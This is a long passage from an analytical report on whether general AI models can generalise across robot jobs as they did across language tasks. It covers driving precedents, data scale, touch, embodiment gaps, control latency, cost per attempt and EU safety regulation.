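An ordinary human driver would therefore have about a 25 percent chance of covering the distance without an injury crash, compared with about 77 percent for a driver as safe as Waymo's system. Tesla's result is consistent with either level of safety, even if "notable" covers every crash with an injury.

Later crash reports are also hard to interpret. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes involving Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab in the two months after its launch. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service, at about 8 kilometres an hour or less, and that the two that caused injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard. A crash rate can't be calculated without the number of miles driven.

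Waymo has much better evidence that its system works, but the comparison doesn't show that end-to-end training explains the difference, because the companies also use different sensors and maps, and Waymo has been running driverless cars for longer.

### Why driving is only a partial precedent

Driving shows that a large learned model can take over most of a pipeline in a physical job where delays and mistakes can kill people, but not that one model can do many physical jobs. Waymo's cars all do the same job with nearly the same bodies. A car needs steering, acceleration and braking, while LingBot-VLA 2.0's format for robot arms and hands has 55 numbers. Waymo is adapting its system to another car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, which is a much smaller change than moving from a gripper to a five-fingered hand, but in July it was still testing that car with a specialist aboard.

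Roads also make driving easier to automate than housework. They have lanes, signs and rules, and a detailed map of them stays mostly accurate from one day to the next, unlike a map of what is in a kitchen drawer. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to handle them correctly.

Waymo could collect early data more easily than most robotics companies will. People could drive its cars normally while the sensors recorded, and the company relied heavily on that manual driving before its driverless miles outnumbered the manual ones. Two-armed robots lack this source of data because people don't already use them for everyday chores such as laundry.

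### A coordinating model with specialists

Single-job robots could become more general without combining all their skills in one model. In a May 2026 IEEE Spectrum essay, Hans Peter Brondmo and colleagues expect a coordinating model to call on specialist models. In a warehouse, for instance, the coordinator might interpret an order, then call one policy to pick the items and another to stack them. Engineers could add a packing policy later without retraining the first two.

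Ambi's commercial software, AmbiOS, has a layer that assembles robot applications from separate skills such as picking, placing and stacking. These skills all use the same pretrained model, PRIME-1, as a foundation, so a system of specialists can still benefit from pretraining.

A coordinator would need to do more than set subgoals. When GPT-6 Astra set them for π0.5 without checking its movements, the pair did no better than π0.5 alone. The coordinator also can't use a skill that nobody has built, so this design would be weakest on the unusual jobs where a general robot would be most useful.

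### The reply from supporters of general models

Goldberg's plan depends on data from one job being useful for the next, and Ambi's experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Satish and colleagues found that models pretrained on public images from outside the warehouse had 23 percent more error in judging distance than models pretrained on Ambi's images. If warehouse robots learn best from warehouse data, then data from handling millions more parcels may do little to help a robot learn to cook.

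MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a May 2025 debate, moderated by Goldberg, in which Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data. Rus said that equations can't capture jobs such as folding laundry, and that robots need data from many homes, hospitals and machines. Tedrake had found that as training data grew to cover more tasks, robots began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers used to program by hand. Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT, replied that without models of how things work, a system may work until it suddenly fails. Aude Billard of EPFL, a Swiss university, warned that more data without structure could produce brittle robots. By the end, Tedrake thought robotics would probably need both data and models.

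Since then, Generalist has found that recording people at work is a faster way to collect data than running robots commercially. By April 2026, it had recorded twice as many hours as Ambi's robots had logged in over five years of commercial operation. It had also announced that GEN-1 "crosses into production-level success rates" on a broad range of skills (Ars Technica, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, 2026). But Generalist measured those rates in its own tests, after fine-tuning the model for each task, while Ambi's robots have handled customers' parcels for years.

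Recordings of people also don't show a robot's own mistakes, as records from working robots do. Physical Intelligence found such records valuable in training π0.7. Its trial service now uses general models for one customer's job at a time. If customers let the company train on the results, it could run Goldberg's cycle on many jobs at once, starting from a general model instead of a parcel sorter.

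## How much physical data exists and whether it carries over between bodies

Robots have far less training data than language models, though the best-known estimate overstates the gap. Recording people as they use handheld grippers has made data much cheaper to collect, and robots trained on more of these recordings succeed more often. A model's knowledge of objects and tasks carries over fairly well to a new robot body, but its knowledge of how to press, grip and recover from a slip mostly doesn't.

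### The 100,000-year estimate

Goldberg's case for starting with one job depends on how much less data robots have than vision-language models. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings reported by August 2025 totaled about one year. If robots keep adding a year of data per year, they will need about 100,000 years to catch up.

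Goldberg credits the first figure to a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the arithmetic, but a calculation from ordinary reading speed gives a similar figure. Someone reading 240 words a minute nonstop would read 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 17 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.

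Newer physical datasets, including Generalist's, are much larger. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi describes a collection of more than 100,000 hours in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). On the same scale:

| Collection | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated set, August 2025 | 8,800 | 1 |
| Xiaomi's handheld-gripper recordings | 100,000 | 11 |
| Generalist's recordings of people at work | 500,000 | 57 |
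| GPT-3's training text, at reading speed | 16 million | 1,800 |
| All of YouTube, by Goldberg's figure | 307 million | 35,000 |
| Text and images behind a large vision-language model | 876 million | 100,000 |

Generalist's collection brings the ratio down from 100,000 to about 1,750. GPT-3 had only about 30 times as much data as Generalist, and it is arguably a fairer comparison than the models of 2025 because the merger of language tasks began with it.

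The forecast of 100,000 years also assumes a constant rate of collection. Generalist added at least 230,000 hours of recordings, or 26 years, between November 2025 and April 2026. Even at that rate, one company would need about 1,600 years to collect 100,000 years of data. But more money would speed up collection. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, recording all 100,000 years (876 million hours) would cost about $17.5 billion and take 440,000 people working full-time for a year. The largest technology companies could spend that much if they were confident it would work.

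### Why the hours are not equivalent

Text covers far more work per hour than a recording of someone doing the work, but it leaves out physical detail. A 200-word recipe takes 50 seconds to read and perhaps an hour to cook, and it doesn't specify how hard to press the knife. At that reading speed, an hour of text contains 14,400 words. An hour of robot commands, recorded at 50 commands a second with 20 numbers each, contains 3.6 million numbers, though most of them barely differ from those in the previous command.

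Variety probably matters more than either count. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), which introduces a robot model called VLAct, argues that even very large robot datasets cover the physical world sparsely, because rooms, objects, tasks, bodies and kinds of contact can combine in so many ways. Twenty objects, twenty rooms and twenty tasks make 8,000 combinations for a single robot. Ambi's machines had logged 22 years of data by 2025, far more than Goldberg's one year of teleoperation, but nearly all of it came from handling parcels.

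On the other hand, a VLA has already learned about objects from the web, so the shortage mainly concerns movement.

The two largest physical collections in the table were also recorded with few or no robots. Recordings from a handheld gripper lack a robot's joint positions and the delay between a command and the movement. Replaying the gripper's path on a robot arm can put the target out of reach, cause a collision or change how the gripper touches the object, according to *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Japan's research institute AIST.

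### Levine's argument against substitutes

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks these differences are a serious problem. In the 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine compares substitutes for robot data to the spork, a utensil that tries to be both a spoon and a fork and is poor at both jobs. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Robot data is expensive, so researchers turn to simulation, videos of people or handheld grippers.
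2. Someone then has to design a correspondence between the substitute and the robot, such as a rule for turning a hand's pose into a gripper's.
3. The substitute helps only with movements that it can represent, that also work on the robot, and for which the model treats the two kinds of data alike.
4. A more capable model gets better at telling the two kinds apart, so this overlap shrinks.
5. Researchers can hide the differences from the model, but that also removes information it could have used.

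Levine concludes that such data can supplement a large amount of real robot data but can't replace it. One reader of Levine's essay objected that tennis players build most of their skill in drills, which are also a substitute for real matches. Another thought that for a humanoid with fingers, data from a robot with a simple gripper might be a worse substitute than data from people.

Physical Intelligence has invested heavily in robot data and Generalist in recordings of people, so each company's view suits its own strategy. Levine has since gone further in the abstract of the 2026 talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, where he notes that most robots still learn mainly from demonstrations and then discusses robots that improve from their own experience on the job. Neither substitute data nor human demonstrations by teleoperation contain that experience.

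### Simulation and video

Goldberg accepts that simulation can train robots to fly, walk and even do backflips. It is much less reliable for teaching them to handle objects, because the result depends on friction and tiny deformations where surfaces meet. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Simulated data can still be a useful supplement. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, pretrained policies on simulated robot arms and then used them on real ones. They trained some of the policies to also predict descriptions of the task that look similar on any robot, such as the path the gripper will take across the camera image. The real robots got 28 percent further through their tasks with this extra training. The comparison shows that the way researchers prepare simulated data affects how much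 of it carries over, though it doesn't isolate the benefit of simulation.

Internet video is the only physical record that approaches the size of the text record, and, as with text, people made it for their own reasons. But Goldberg describes recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat video as an unsolved problem. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, lists further difficulties even with video from wearable cameras: the hand often hides small objects, a robot hand usually has fewer joints than a human one, and the video doesn't record force.

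*Imitating What Works* (2026) partly avoids this problem by splitting a task into grasping an object and moving it. Human video can show how the object should move once it is held, but not how a two-fingered gripper should grasp it. The grasp also has to suit the next movement, since a robot that picks up a jug by its spout can't pour from it. The method therefore uses simulation as a second substitute for robot data, testing movements and grasps and discarding those that fail. It also trains a separate model to score grasps.

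World-action models use video differently. Their developers start with a model that has learned to predict video, then train it to predict both what the camera will see next and the actions that lead there. The hope is that a model that can predict how a towel will fall has learned something about handling towels. Such models do well on some tests and badly on others, as these success rates from *Beyond Data Scaling* show:

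| Model | Type | RoboTwin 2.0, varied scenes | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | World-action model | 91.8% | 2.0% |
| VLAct | VLA | 90.8% | 7.6% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 76.8% | 6.9% |

With 550 demonstrations for each RoboTwin task, Fast-WAM did as well as any VLA in the table. RoboDojo is much harder for all the models. On the August 2026 leaderboard, the best entry labelled as a world-action model succeeded 3.8 percent of the time, and the best entry overall 19.3 percent. The entries differ in data and computing power, so the ranking doesn't show that predicting video is a mistake, but there is little sign yet that predicting video makes up for missing robot data. One possible reason, given by Domae and colleagues, is that a predicted video specifies how the scene should change, but the robot still needs a movement that produces the change with its own body.

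### Xiaomi's scaling experiment

Xiaomi's experiment tests more directly whether gripper recordings can supply most of a robot's training data. People made the recordings in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoors. Labelling 100,000 hours by hand would have been impractical, so Xiaomi cut the recordings into pieces of equal length and had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model describe how the grippers and objects moved in each piece. This took about two weeks.

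The robot model itself is a VLA that started from a smaller Qwen vision-language model. It trained in two stages:

1. In pretraining, it learned from gripper recordings to produce the movements that turn the current scene into the one described.
2. In post-training, it learned from about 10,000 hours of other data to control robots and follow ordinary instructions. More than 7,200 of those hours came from Xiaomi's own robots.

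To measure the effect of scale, Xiaomi varied the amount of pretraining data and the model size. It lacked the resources to repeat pretraining on the full collection, so the comparison stops at about 20,000 hours. The robots then packed bags, put away shoes, and tidied tables and sofas. These jobs were in the post-training data, but the rooms and the particular objects were new.

| Gripper recordings in pretraining | Model size (parameters) | Success rate |
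|---|---|---|
| None | 5 billion | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 5 billion | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 5 billion | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 5 billion | 75% |
| 20,000 hours | 2 billion | 61% |
| 20,000 hours | 10 billion | 79% |

Every model had the same post-training, so the rise from 26 to 75 percent is good evidence that gripper recordings help a robot. The gain was largest for shoes, where success rose from zero to 75 percent. More data and larger models both helped, as they had in language. With 5,000 hours or less, the model began to memorise its training data and its predictions for other recordings got worse, which suggests that the amount of data limited performance more than model size did.

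The returns are already shrinking, however. The first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points and the next 17,500 added 22. The last doubling cut failures from 31 to 25 percent, or by about a fifth. If every further doubling did the same, reaching 1 percent would take 15 more doublings:

$$20{,}000 \times 2^{15} \approx 655 \text{ million hours} \approx 75{,}000 \text{ years}$$

That is surprisingly close to Goldberg's figure, though an extrapolation from two measurements could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The extrapolation also assumes that developers rely on pretraining alone. Generalist's 99 percent success rates after an hour of robot data suggest that fine-tuning can make a robot reliable at a known job with much less data.

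New combinations of skills are a harder test than new rooms. Xiaomi's model was trained on demonstrations from RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark. It then succeeded on 80 percent of basic tasks, 57 percent of longer tasks it had trained on, and 32 percent of longer tasks it hadn't. That last rate is low, but π0.5 succeeded on only 1 percent of the same tasks.

These results support Levine's conclusion better than the reasoning behind it. Every Xiaomi model learned from thousands of hours of robot data, with gripper recordings as a supplement, though in the full version the recordings were ten times the size of the robot data. The results give no sign that larger models benefit less from substitutes, since Xiaomi's largest model had the highest success rate. But Xiaomi didn't test the small and large models without pretraining, so the results can't show how much the recordings helped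 each one.

Xiaomi also fine-tuned its model and π0.5 on the same 36 hours of data for four new jobs, such as refilling a printer. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75 percent of trials and π0.5 in 40 percent, with ten trials per job. Earlier training on data from Xiaomi's robots may explain part of its model's advantage.

### Brooks's argument about touch

More hours of recordings won't help if they leave out something essential. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argues that they leave out touch. Brooks has built robots for decades, at MIT and at several companies, and his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots. He criticizes the plan to replace manual workers with humanoids, which makes sense only if humanoids become about as good with their hands as people. He calls the idea that this will happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

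Tesla and the humanoid company Figure planned to train their robots mainly on video of people at work. Supporters point out that learning from raw data has already succeeded in speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks replies that in those cases engineers had first worked out how to record or prepare the right information. Speech systems, for example, usually cut sound into short frames and separate it into frequency bands. These techniques grew out of work on telephones, which had established what a listener needs to understand speech. No one has a comparable method for touch, and a network that learns from video never receives the touch information that hands depend on.

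Teleoperation doesn't solve the problem either. Brooks cites a colleague, Benjie Holson, who observes that operators get no force feedback at the wrist and no real sense of touch, can do little more than open and close the robot's fingers, and work to a precision of about 1 to 3 centimetres. Towels and T-shirts are popular demonstrations partly because operators can fold them despite these limits. Holson's list of harder tasks includes hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out.

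A year later, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, tested how much touch helps. They used a simulated gripper with a soft pad on each fingertip. The pads show how deeply an object presses in and which way the surface stretches. GPT-6 Astra first studied 40 demonstrations of each task and wrote itself a guide, with sample touch images. One piece of advice was that if the pads deform more but the object doesn't advance, the robot should back off and try a different angle. Astra then controlled the gripper directly, for one to five steps at a time. These are some of the success rates, over 100 attempts per task:

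| Method | Touch | Inserting a tube | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No | 25% | 43.0% |
| Astra | No | 31% | not tested |
| Astra | Yes | 99% | 93.8% |
| N0-TWAM, pretrained on touch data | Yes | 99% | 84.6% |
| N0-VTLA, pretrained on touch data | Yes | 95% | 96.2% |

Touch made a large difference when inserting the tube, which supports Brooks's main point. Without it, Astra kept pressing down, pulling back and trying again at nearly the same angle. Touch mattered less in other tasks. π0.5 lifted a bottle every time without it, though it rarely lifted a can.

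The results also count against the claim that nobody collects the data. The two N0 models were pretrained on a large amount of touch data. Astra came close to the better one without this pretraining, so a general model may need only a few dozen demonstrations to start using touch.

This is still a long way from human dexterity. All the tests ran in simulation, which is least reliable when modeling contact, and the gripper had only two fingers, with no finger joints to coordinate. Astra also did badly with simulated hands in the Galbot team's tests. Brooks's forecast about humanoid hands is therefore still unresolved, but a lack of touch data looks like a smaller obstacle than it did in 2025.

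### What carries over to a new body

Touch data has another weakness, which is that it may not transfer. Domae and colleagues note that the same sensor reading can mean a different kind of contact on another robot, depending on where the sensor sits and how it measures. They call the general problem the embodiment gap, the work left over when a shared model has to run on a particular robot. Their survey covers 21 systems or groups of systems:

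| What robots can share | What someone still has to do on the new robot |
|---|---|
| The meaning of a task, and a plan for it | Provide a skill for each step of the plan |
| Which object to use and where to touch it | Find a way to reach and grip it with this hand |
| How the object should move | Find movements and forces that produce that motion |
| Recorded hand movements | Match camera positions, directions and command rate, then adjust the contact |
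| A description of the robot's joints | Correct for slipping, grip force and the controller's response |

The closer the shared part is to physical movement, the more it depends on the robot's body. Even a command like "move the hand slightly forward" can make one robot press harder than another. The difference rarely matters when a robot is pushing a box, but it can ruin an attempt to insert one part into another.

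Stopping safely and recovering after a failure were not the main work remaining for any of the 21 systems, because few researchers have reached that stage. Papers also give few details of the work people did to get a robot running. Domae and colleagues checked nine groups of systems and found no count of safety stops, interventions or recoveries for seven of them. A high success rate on a new robot may therefore depend a lot on the work of the staff who set it up.

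Researchers have measured some transfer between robots, but it is incomplete. Sridhar and colleagues pretrained policies on three simulated arms, then gave them 50 demonstrations per task on each new robot. When the policies also learned to predict gripper paths and similar descriptions, 3,000 demonstrations per task from other arms were often at least as useful as 900 from the new robot. The data from other arms did much worse on one new robot, which had a gripper the policies had never encountered. Policies seem to transfer more easily to a new arm than to a new gripper, and π0.7's shirt folding on unfamiliar industrial arms fits this pattern.

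VLAct's developers tried a bigger change of body, training the model on a single arm and a two-armed robot and then fine-tuning it for a simulated humanoid. With a fifth of the humanoid's data, it succeeded 49.5 percent of the time. The same vision-language model without the earlier robot training needed all the data to reach 48.8 percent. Training on other bodies therefore replaced about four fifths of the humanoid's data.

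### Whether actions have an equivalent of text

Text suits language models partly because a sentence is the same on any computer, whereas a robot command varies with the robot. The nearest equivalent for robots is probably the change in the hand's position and angle, measured from where the hand is now. Xiaomi used this measure to combine gripper recordings with data from several robots, lining up the directions so that "forward" meant the same thing for every hand. GPT-6 Astra also did far better on some tests with hand positions than with joint angles.

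But this format mainly suits arms with simple grippers. It doesn't describe force, how to coordinate five fingers, or how to keep a walking robot upright. Lists with a reserved place for each joint, like LingBot-VLA 2.0's, can include fingers, but other robots learn nothing from a place that only one robot uses.

VLAct tested how much a shared output format helps. Its format is a list of 20 numbers, but single-armed and two-armed robots share only the one that opens and closes a gripper. On RoboTwin, the model succeeded 78.5 percent of the time with separate outputs for each robot, 79.5 percent with a simple shared output and 80.5 percent with the partly shared list. The shared format helped only a little, so it isn't enough by itself, as was also the case with decaNLP and T5.

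A movement can be described more abstractly than by motor commands, for example as a path across the camera image or as a written instruction. More abstract descriptions work for more robot bodies but specify less of the movement. Written instructions work for the most bodies, but they still need a policy that can carry them out on the particular robot.

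## Speed, reliability and cost in the physical world

General models spread through language work partly because people could adapt them cheaply, tolerate their mistakes and share the cost of training them. All three advantages are weaker in robotics, where a new job usually still needs recordings and fine-tuning, a failed attempt can break something, and companies are adding robots one site at a time. The most capable general models are also too slow and expensive to control robots directly in most jobs, though they are improving quickly.

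### Teaching a robot a new job

A written request is often enough for a chatbot, but it leaves out many details a robot needs. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, gives the example of "put away the groceries", which doesn't specify where the milk goes or which way the labels should face. Like Skild, Paxton thinks a single demonstration would specify the job better. GEN-1.5 and S1 can work from one demonstration, but still fail too often for most paid jobs.

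Fine-tuning is more reliable but takes longer. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, Physical Intelligence used 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up*. Across several household tasks of this kind, the company's robot succeeded 52 percent of the time, and on almost all of them it took four to ten times as long as a person. A factory that will repeat a job for years can justify eight hours of recording much more easily than a household with a few socks to turn.

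General language models can also adapt by practising, which costs little. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid and had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks. It kept only the notes and code it had written, then tried each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But practice has so far worked least well on the chores people would most like to hand over. Across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

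### What a mistake costs

A chatbot user can discard a bad paragraph and ask for another, but a robot that drops a glass can't try again with the same glass, and its next attempt starts with broken pieces on the floor. Even in simulation, Astra couldn't always undo its mistakes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a run in which Astra hung up a pair of headphones, went back to adjust one earcup and pulled them off the stand. It ran out of steps before it could hang them up again.

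If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure costs a further $f$ to put right, the average cost of one success is

$$\frac{c+(1-p)f}{p}$$

Suppose a chatbot's draft costs half a cent and is usable 80 percent of the time, and each unusable draft takes 5 cents' worth of someone's time to reject. A usable draft then costs about 2 cents. Suppose a robot's attempt to put away a glass also costs half a cent and works 80 percent of the time, but each failure costs $3 in broken glass and sweeping. Each glass put away then costs 76 cents. At 99 percent success the cost falls to about 4 cents, and at 99.9 percent to less than 1 cent. These prices are invented, but they show why a success rate that is fine for a chatbot can be too low for a robot.

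Long jobs need even more reliable steps, as they do for language-model agents. If clearing a table takes twenty steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the robot finishes only about 82 percent of the time ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$). To finish 99 percent of the time, it would need each step to succeed 99.95 percent of the time. Retrying each failed step once, with the same chance of success, would let it finish 99.8 percent of the time, but the robot would have to notice every failure and be able to undo it.

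In a factory, small differences in reliability decide how many people have to watch the robots. A robot that makes one attempt a minute makes 480 in an eight-hour shift. If each failure takes a person five minutes to fix, and failures never coincide, the staffing works out like this:

| Success per attempt | Failures per shift | Staff time per robot | Robots per attendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 4 hours | 2 |
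| 99% | About 5 | 24 minutes | 20 |
| 99.9% | About one every two days | 2.4 minutes | 200 |

The 99 percent success rate that GEN-1 reached after fine-tuning would therefore be good enough for some factories. It would be far too low for a home, where nobody wants five failures a day, or for a job in which one failure could injure someone.

### Running a fast model under a slow one

A robot's control rate is the number of commands it receives each second. At 50 commands a second, a model that computed them one by one would have 20 milliseconds for each. ScaleVLA took 384 milliseconds on a real robot, so it has to work in action chunks. Each chunk must last until the next one is ready:

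$$H \ge r\,\tau$$

Here $H$ is the number of commands in the chunk, $r$ is the control rate and $\tau$ is the delay in seconds. With ScaleVLA's delay and 50 commands a second, the chunk needs at least 20 commands.

Longer chunks make the robot slower to react, because it keeps following a plan based on an old image. On a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres a second, a part travels about 4 centimetres during ScaleVLA's delay and about 4 metres during a 40-second call to GPT-6 Astra, the average length in Galbot's walking test.

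The best chunk length also varies from moment to moment. When Astra had to plan four movements at a time on RoboDojo, it used about a sixth as many tokens as when it planned one, but its success rate fell from 15.6 to 11.4 percent. When it could choose between one and four, its success rate rose to 20 percent, and it still used less than half as many tokens as when it always planned one. A robot can safely plan far ahead while crossing empty space, but needs fresh images near contact.

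Many systems now run a slow model above a fast one. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-VLA*, describe a design that thinks longer only when it is unsure:

1. A planning model looks at the scene and its record of progress, then writes the next subtask, such as putting a cup in the sink.
2. If the probabilities of the words it chose suggest that it is confident, the robot goes ahead.
3. If not, the planner proposes several subtasks. A second model predicts what the camera would see after each, and a third scores the predictions. A final model uses the best candidates to choose the subtask.
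4. A fast policy turns the subtask into action chunks.

The extra thinking made the choice of subtask more accurate. On real jobs lasting up to 12 minutes, including making tea and cleaning a room, the full system succeeded more often than the fast policy given only the overall instruction.

An even faster layer of ordinary control software moves the joints and keeps a walking robot balanced. Astra, using the manufacturer's walking controller, completed all three walking trials on a real Unitree G1 humanoid and two of three trials of picking up an object. One of the pick-up trials took more than an hour.

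### When the world doesn't wait

This division of labour keeps a robot moving while the slow model computes, but the instruction may be out of date by the time it arrives. Most simulators pause while the model computes, so their results don't show the effect of this delay. RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, while Astra computed for an average of 55 minutes per attempt.

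Objects in motion can be difficult to handle even with the clock stopped. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes an improved Astra agent that stacked blocks in every RoboDojo attempt and sorted objects in 98 percent. It picked the correct item from a conveyor in only 34 percent, though this was up from 4 percent with direct control.

A model can predict where a part on a steady conveyor will be and aim for that spot, but it can't do that with a child, a pet or a pan of oil. Stopping isn't always safe when a robot can't determine what to do. A humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall, and if a robot pauses to compute its next move while a tap is on, the water keeps running. In one simulated kitchen, Astra kept pushing a tap handle that it needed to turn while the sink overflowed.

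The fast policy would have to recognise such emergencies and respond without waiting. But recognising some dangers takes a large model's general knowledge, and nobody has yet shown how to give a small, fast model enough of it. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* proposes tests that would at least measure this problem. In these tests, the clock keeps running and the robot has deadlines for duties that nobody mentions, such as closing a refrigerator within a minute.

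### The price of an attempt

Direct control is expensive as well as slow. Galbot's 50 direct attempts on RoboDojo used 1.13 billion tokens, about 23 million each, according to *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives a rule of thumb of about one dollar per million tokens, which puts the cost of an attempt at roughly $23. The rate is low because nearly all the tokens are earlier inputs that the service has stored. Even if those were free, the remaining tokens would cost about $7 per attempt at Astra's launch prices.

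Failed attempts cost money too, so the price of a success is higher. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, gives a lower figure from a real two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) covers much harder tasks on real robots:

| Test | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
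| Astra alone, RoboDojo (simulated) | $23 | 26% | $87 |
| Astra reviewing π0.5, RoboDojo (simulated) | $12.50 | 48% | $26 |
| Astra choosing and picking up objects, Toloka | $5 | 90% | $5.60 |
| Best language model, hardest real-robot tasks | $11.50 | 10% | $115 |

An average direct attempt on RoboDojo involved 31 seconds of movement. At $20 an hour, a person who did the job in that time would cost 17 cents, and Astra's $87 is about 500 times as much. Specialised robot policies are far cheaper to run. A small VLA on one rented processor, at an assumed $3 an hour, would use about 3 cents of computation in 31 seconds. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra took 28 minutes per RoboDojo attempt, more than ten times as long as a family of VLAs.

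The gap is closing quickly. The agent in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* used 65 percent fewer tokens and succeeded more often. The same saving would cut the $23 to about $8. Playground rates robot policies by their odds of outscoring π0 on the same benchmark. For two years the leader's odds doubled about every five months, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Playground projects that if that pace lasts another year, the best model will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at about $12 and three minutes each.

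Three months is a short basis for a forecast. The projected saving also comes entirely from fewer failures, and a model that already succeeds nine times in ten can cut its cost by only another tenth that way. Any further saving has to come from cheaper tokens or fewer of them. At $12, the model would still cost about 70 times as much as a person, who does the job for 17 cents. Assuming the cost of running the model then fell tenfold a year, it would match the person's cost in just under two more years. Jobs that are dangerous or hard to staff could justify the cost sooner.

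### Robots at work in 2026

Abhinav Gupta, co-founder and president of Skild AI, says in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) that robots will spread one deployment at a time, with factories first and homes last. ChatGPT reached the public through a web page, but each robot deployment needs a machine, a place for it to work, and people to install it and deal with its failures.

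Skild has still grown quickly. Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*, reports that by September its software ran on hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies, up from eight companies earlier in the year. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, ten months after its first commercial deployment. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900 robots, that would be roughly $110,000 to $500,000 per robot per year. This is high enough that some of the revenue probably comes from development work or from robots not yet in regular use. NVIDIA, which has invested in Skild, describes the 60 as "deployment partnerships", which could include both.

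Skild released S1 only in August, so little of this revenue can be evidence for learning from one video. The company has tested S1 at NVIDIA's Houston factory and plans to deploy it more widely by 2027 (Crow, 2026, *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*). Physical Intelligence is at an earlier commercial stage. It names 18 companies that have worked with it or tried its service, in countries including Japan and Switzerland.

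*Introducing PhAIL*, a March 2026 benchmark on real hardware, measured how often people have to step in, which customer numbers don't show. It tested four publicly available models after training them on its own task. In one typical result, the robot moved about half of eight items in four minutes and needed an operator's help every four minutes. None of the models was close to ready for production. Newer models may do much better, but machines built for one job, such as Ambi's parcel sorters and Waymo's cars, still have the longest working records.

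### Who shares the training cost

Because so few robots are at work, each has to cover a large share of the cost of a general model. A robot that makes 480 attempts a day, 250 days a year, makes 120,000 a year. If a developer spent $1 billion on a robot model and 500 robots used it, training would add almost $17 to the cost of each attempt in the first year. Lowering that to one cent would take more than 800,000 robots. In the earlier language-model example, training added a tenth of a cent to the cost of each request.

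Robot models have so far been much cheaper to train than leading AI models. Epoch AI's *Compute for robotic manipulation* estimated that the largest ones used about 1 percent as much computation. But Skild alone has raised more than $2 billion, and its investors will want to earn that money back from robotics.

General language models avoid most of this problem because programmers and office workers already pay for them. They now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Playground suspects that laboratories have started training them specifically for robots, because the newest leading models are much better at controlling robots than their coding scores would predict. If so, revenue from customers who don't use robots is helping to fund that training.

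### Approval for a machine, not a model

Safety rules also slow adoption. In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must show that a machine meets the regulation's health and safety requirements before attaching the CE mark, according to the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. Their risk assessment must consider the machine's intended use, so a robot approved for packing boxes is not automatically approved for cutting meat. Manufacturers cannot get a general model approved once for every robot and job under these rules. People who modify machinery will also have to assess the risks, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, so a customer who gives a robot a very different job may have to repeat some of the manufacturer's work.

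The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of machinery that need an outside assessor. Two involve machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot's arm when someone comes near. A model that only decides how to fold a shirt would probably fall outside these categories if separate, conventional software stopped the arm. Robot makers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep some specialist components.

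It is unclear which models count as self-evolving, because the regulation gives no explicit technical definition, as the certification company Intertek (2025) points out. Popa considers a model like S1, which does tasks absent from its training data, to be exactly what the rule was written for. But S1's weights stay the same when it watches a new video, so a manufacturer could argue that the model hasn't evolved.

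### The seven causes in robotics

| Cause of the language merger | In robotics | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One shared input and output format | Partly present | Hand positions work across many arms with simple grippers, but don't describe force, fingers or walking |
| A vast record that already existed | Absent | Online video lacks force and exact movement, so companies pay for recordings; Generalist's 57 years compare with 1,800 years of reading for GPT-3 |
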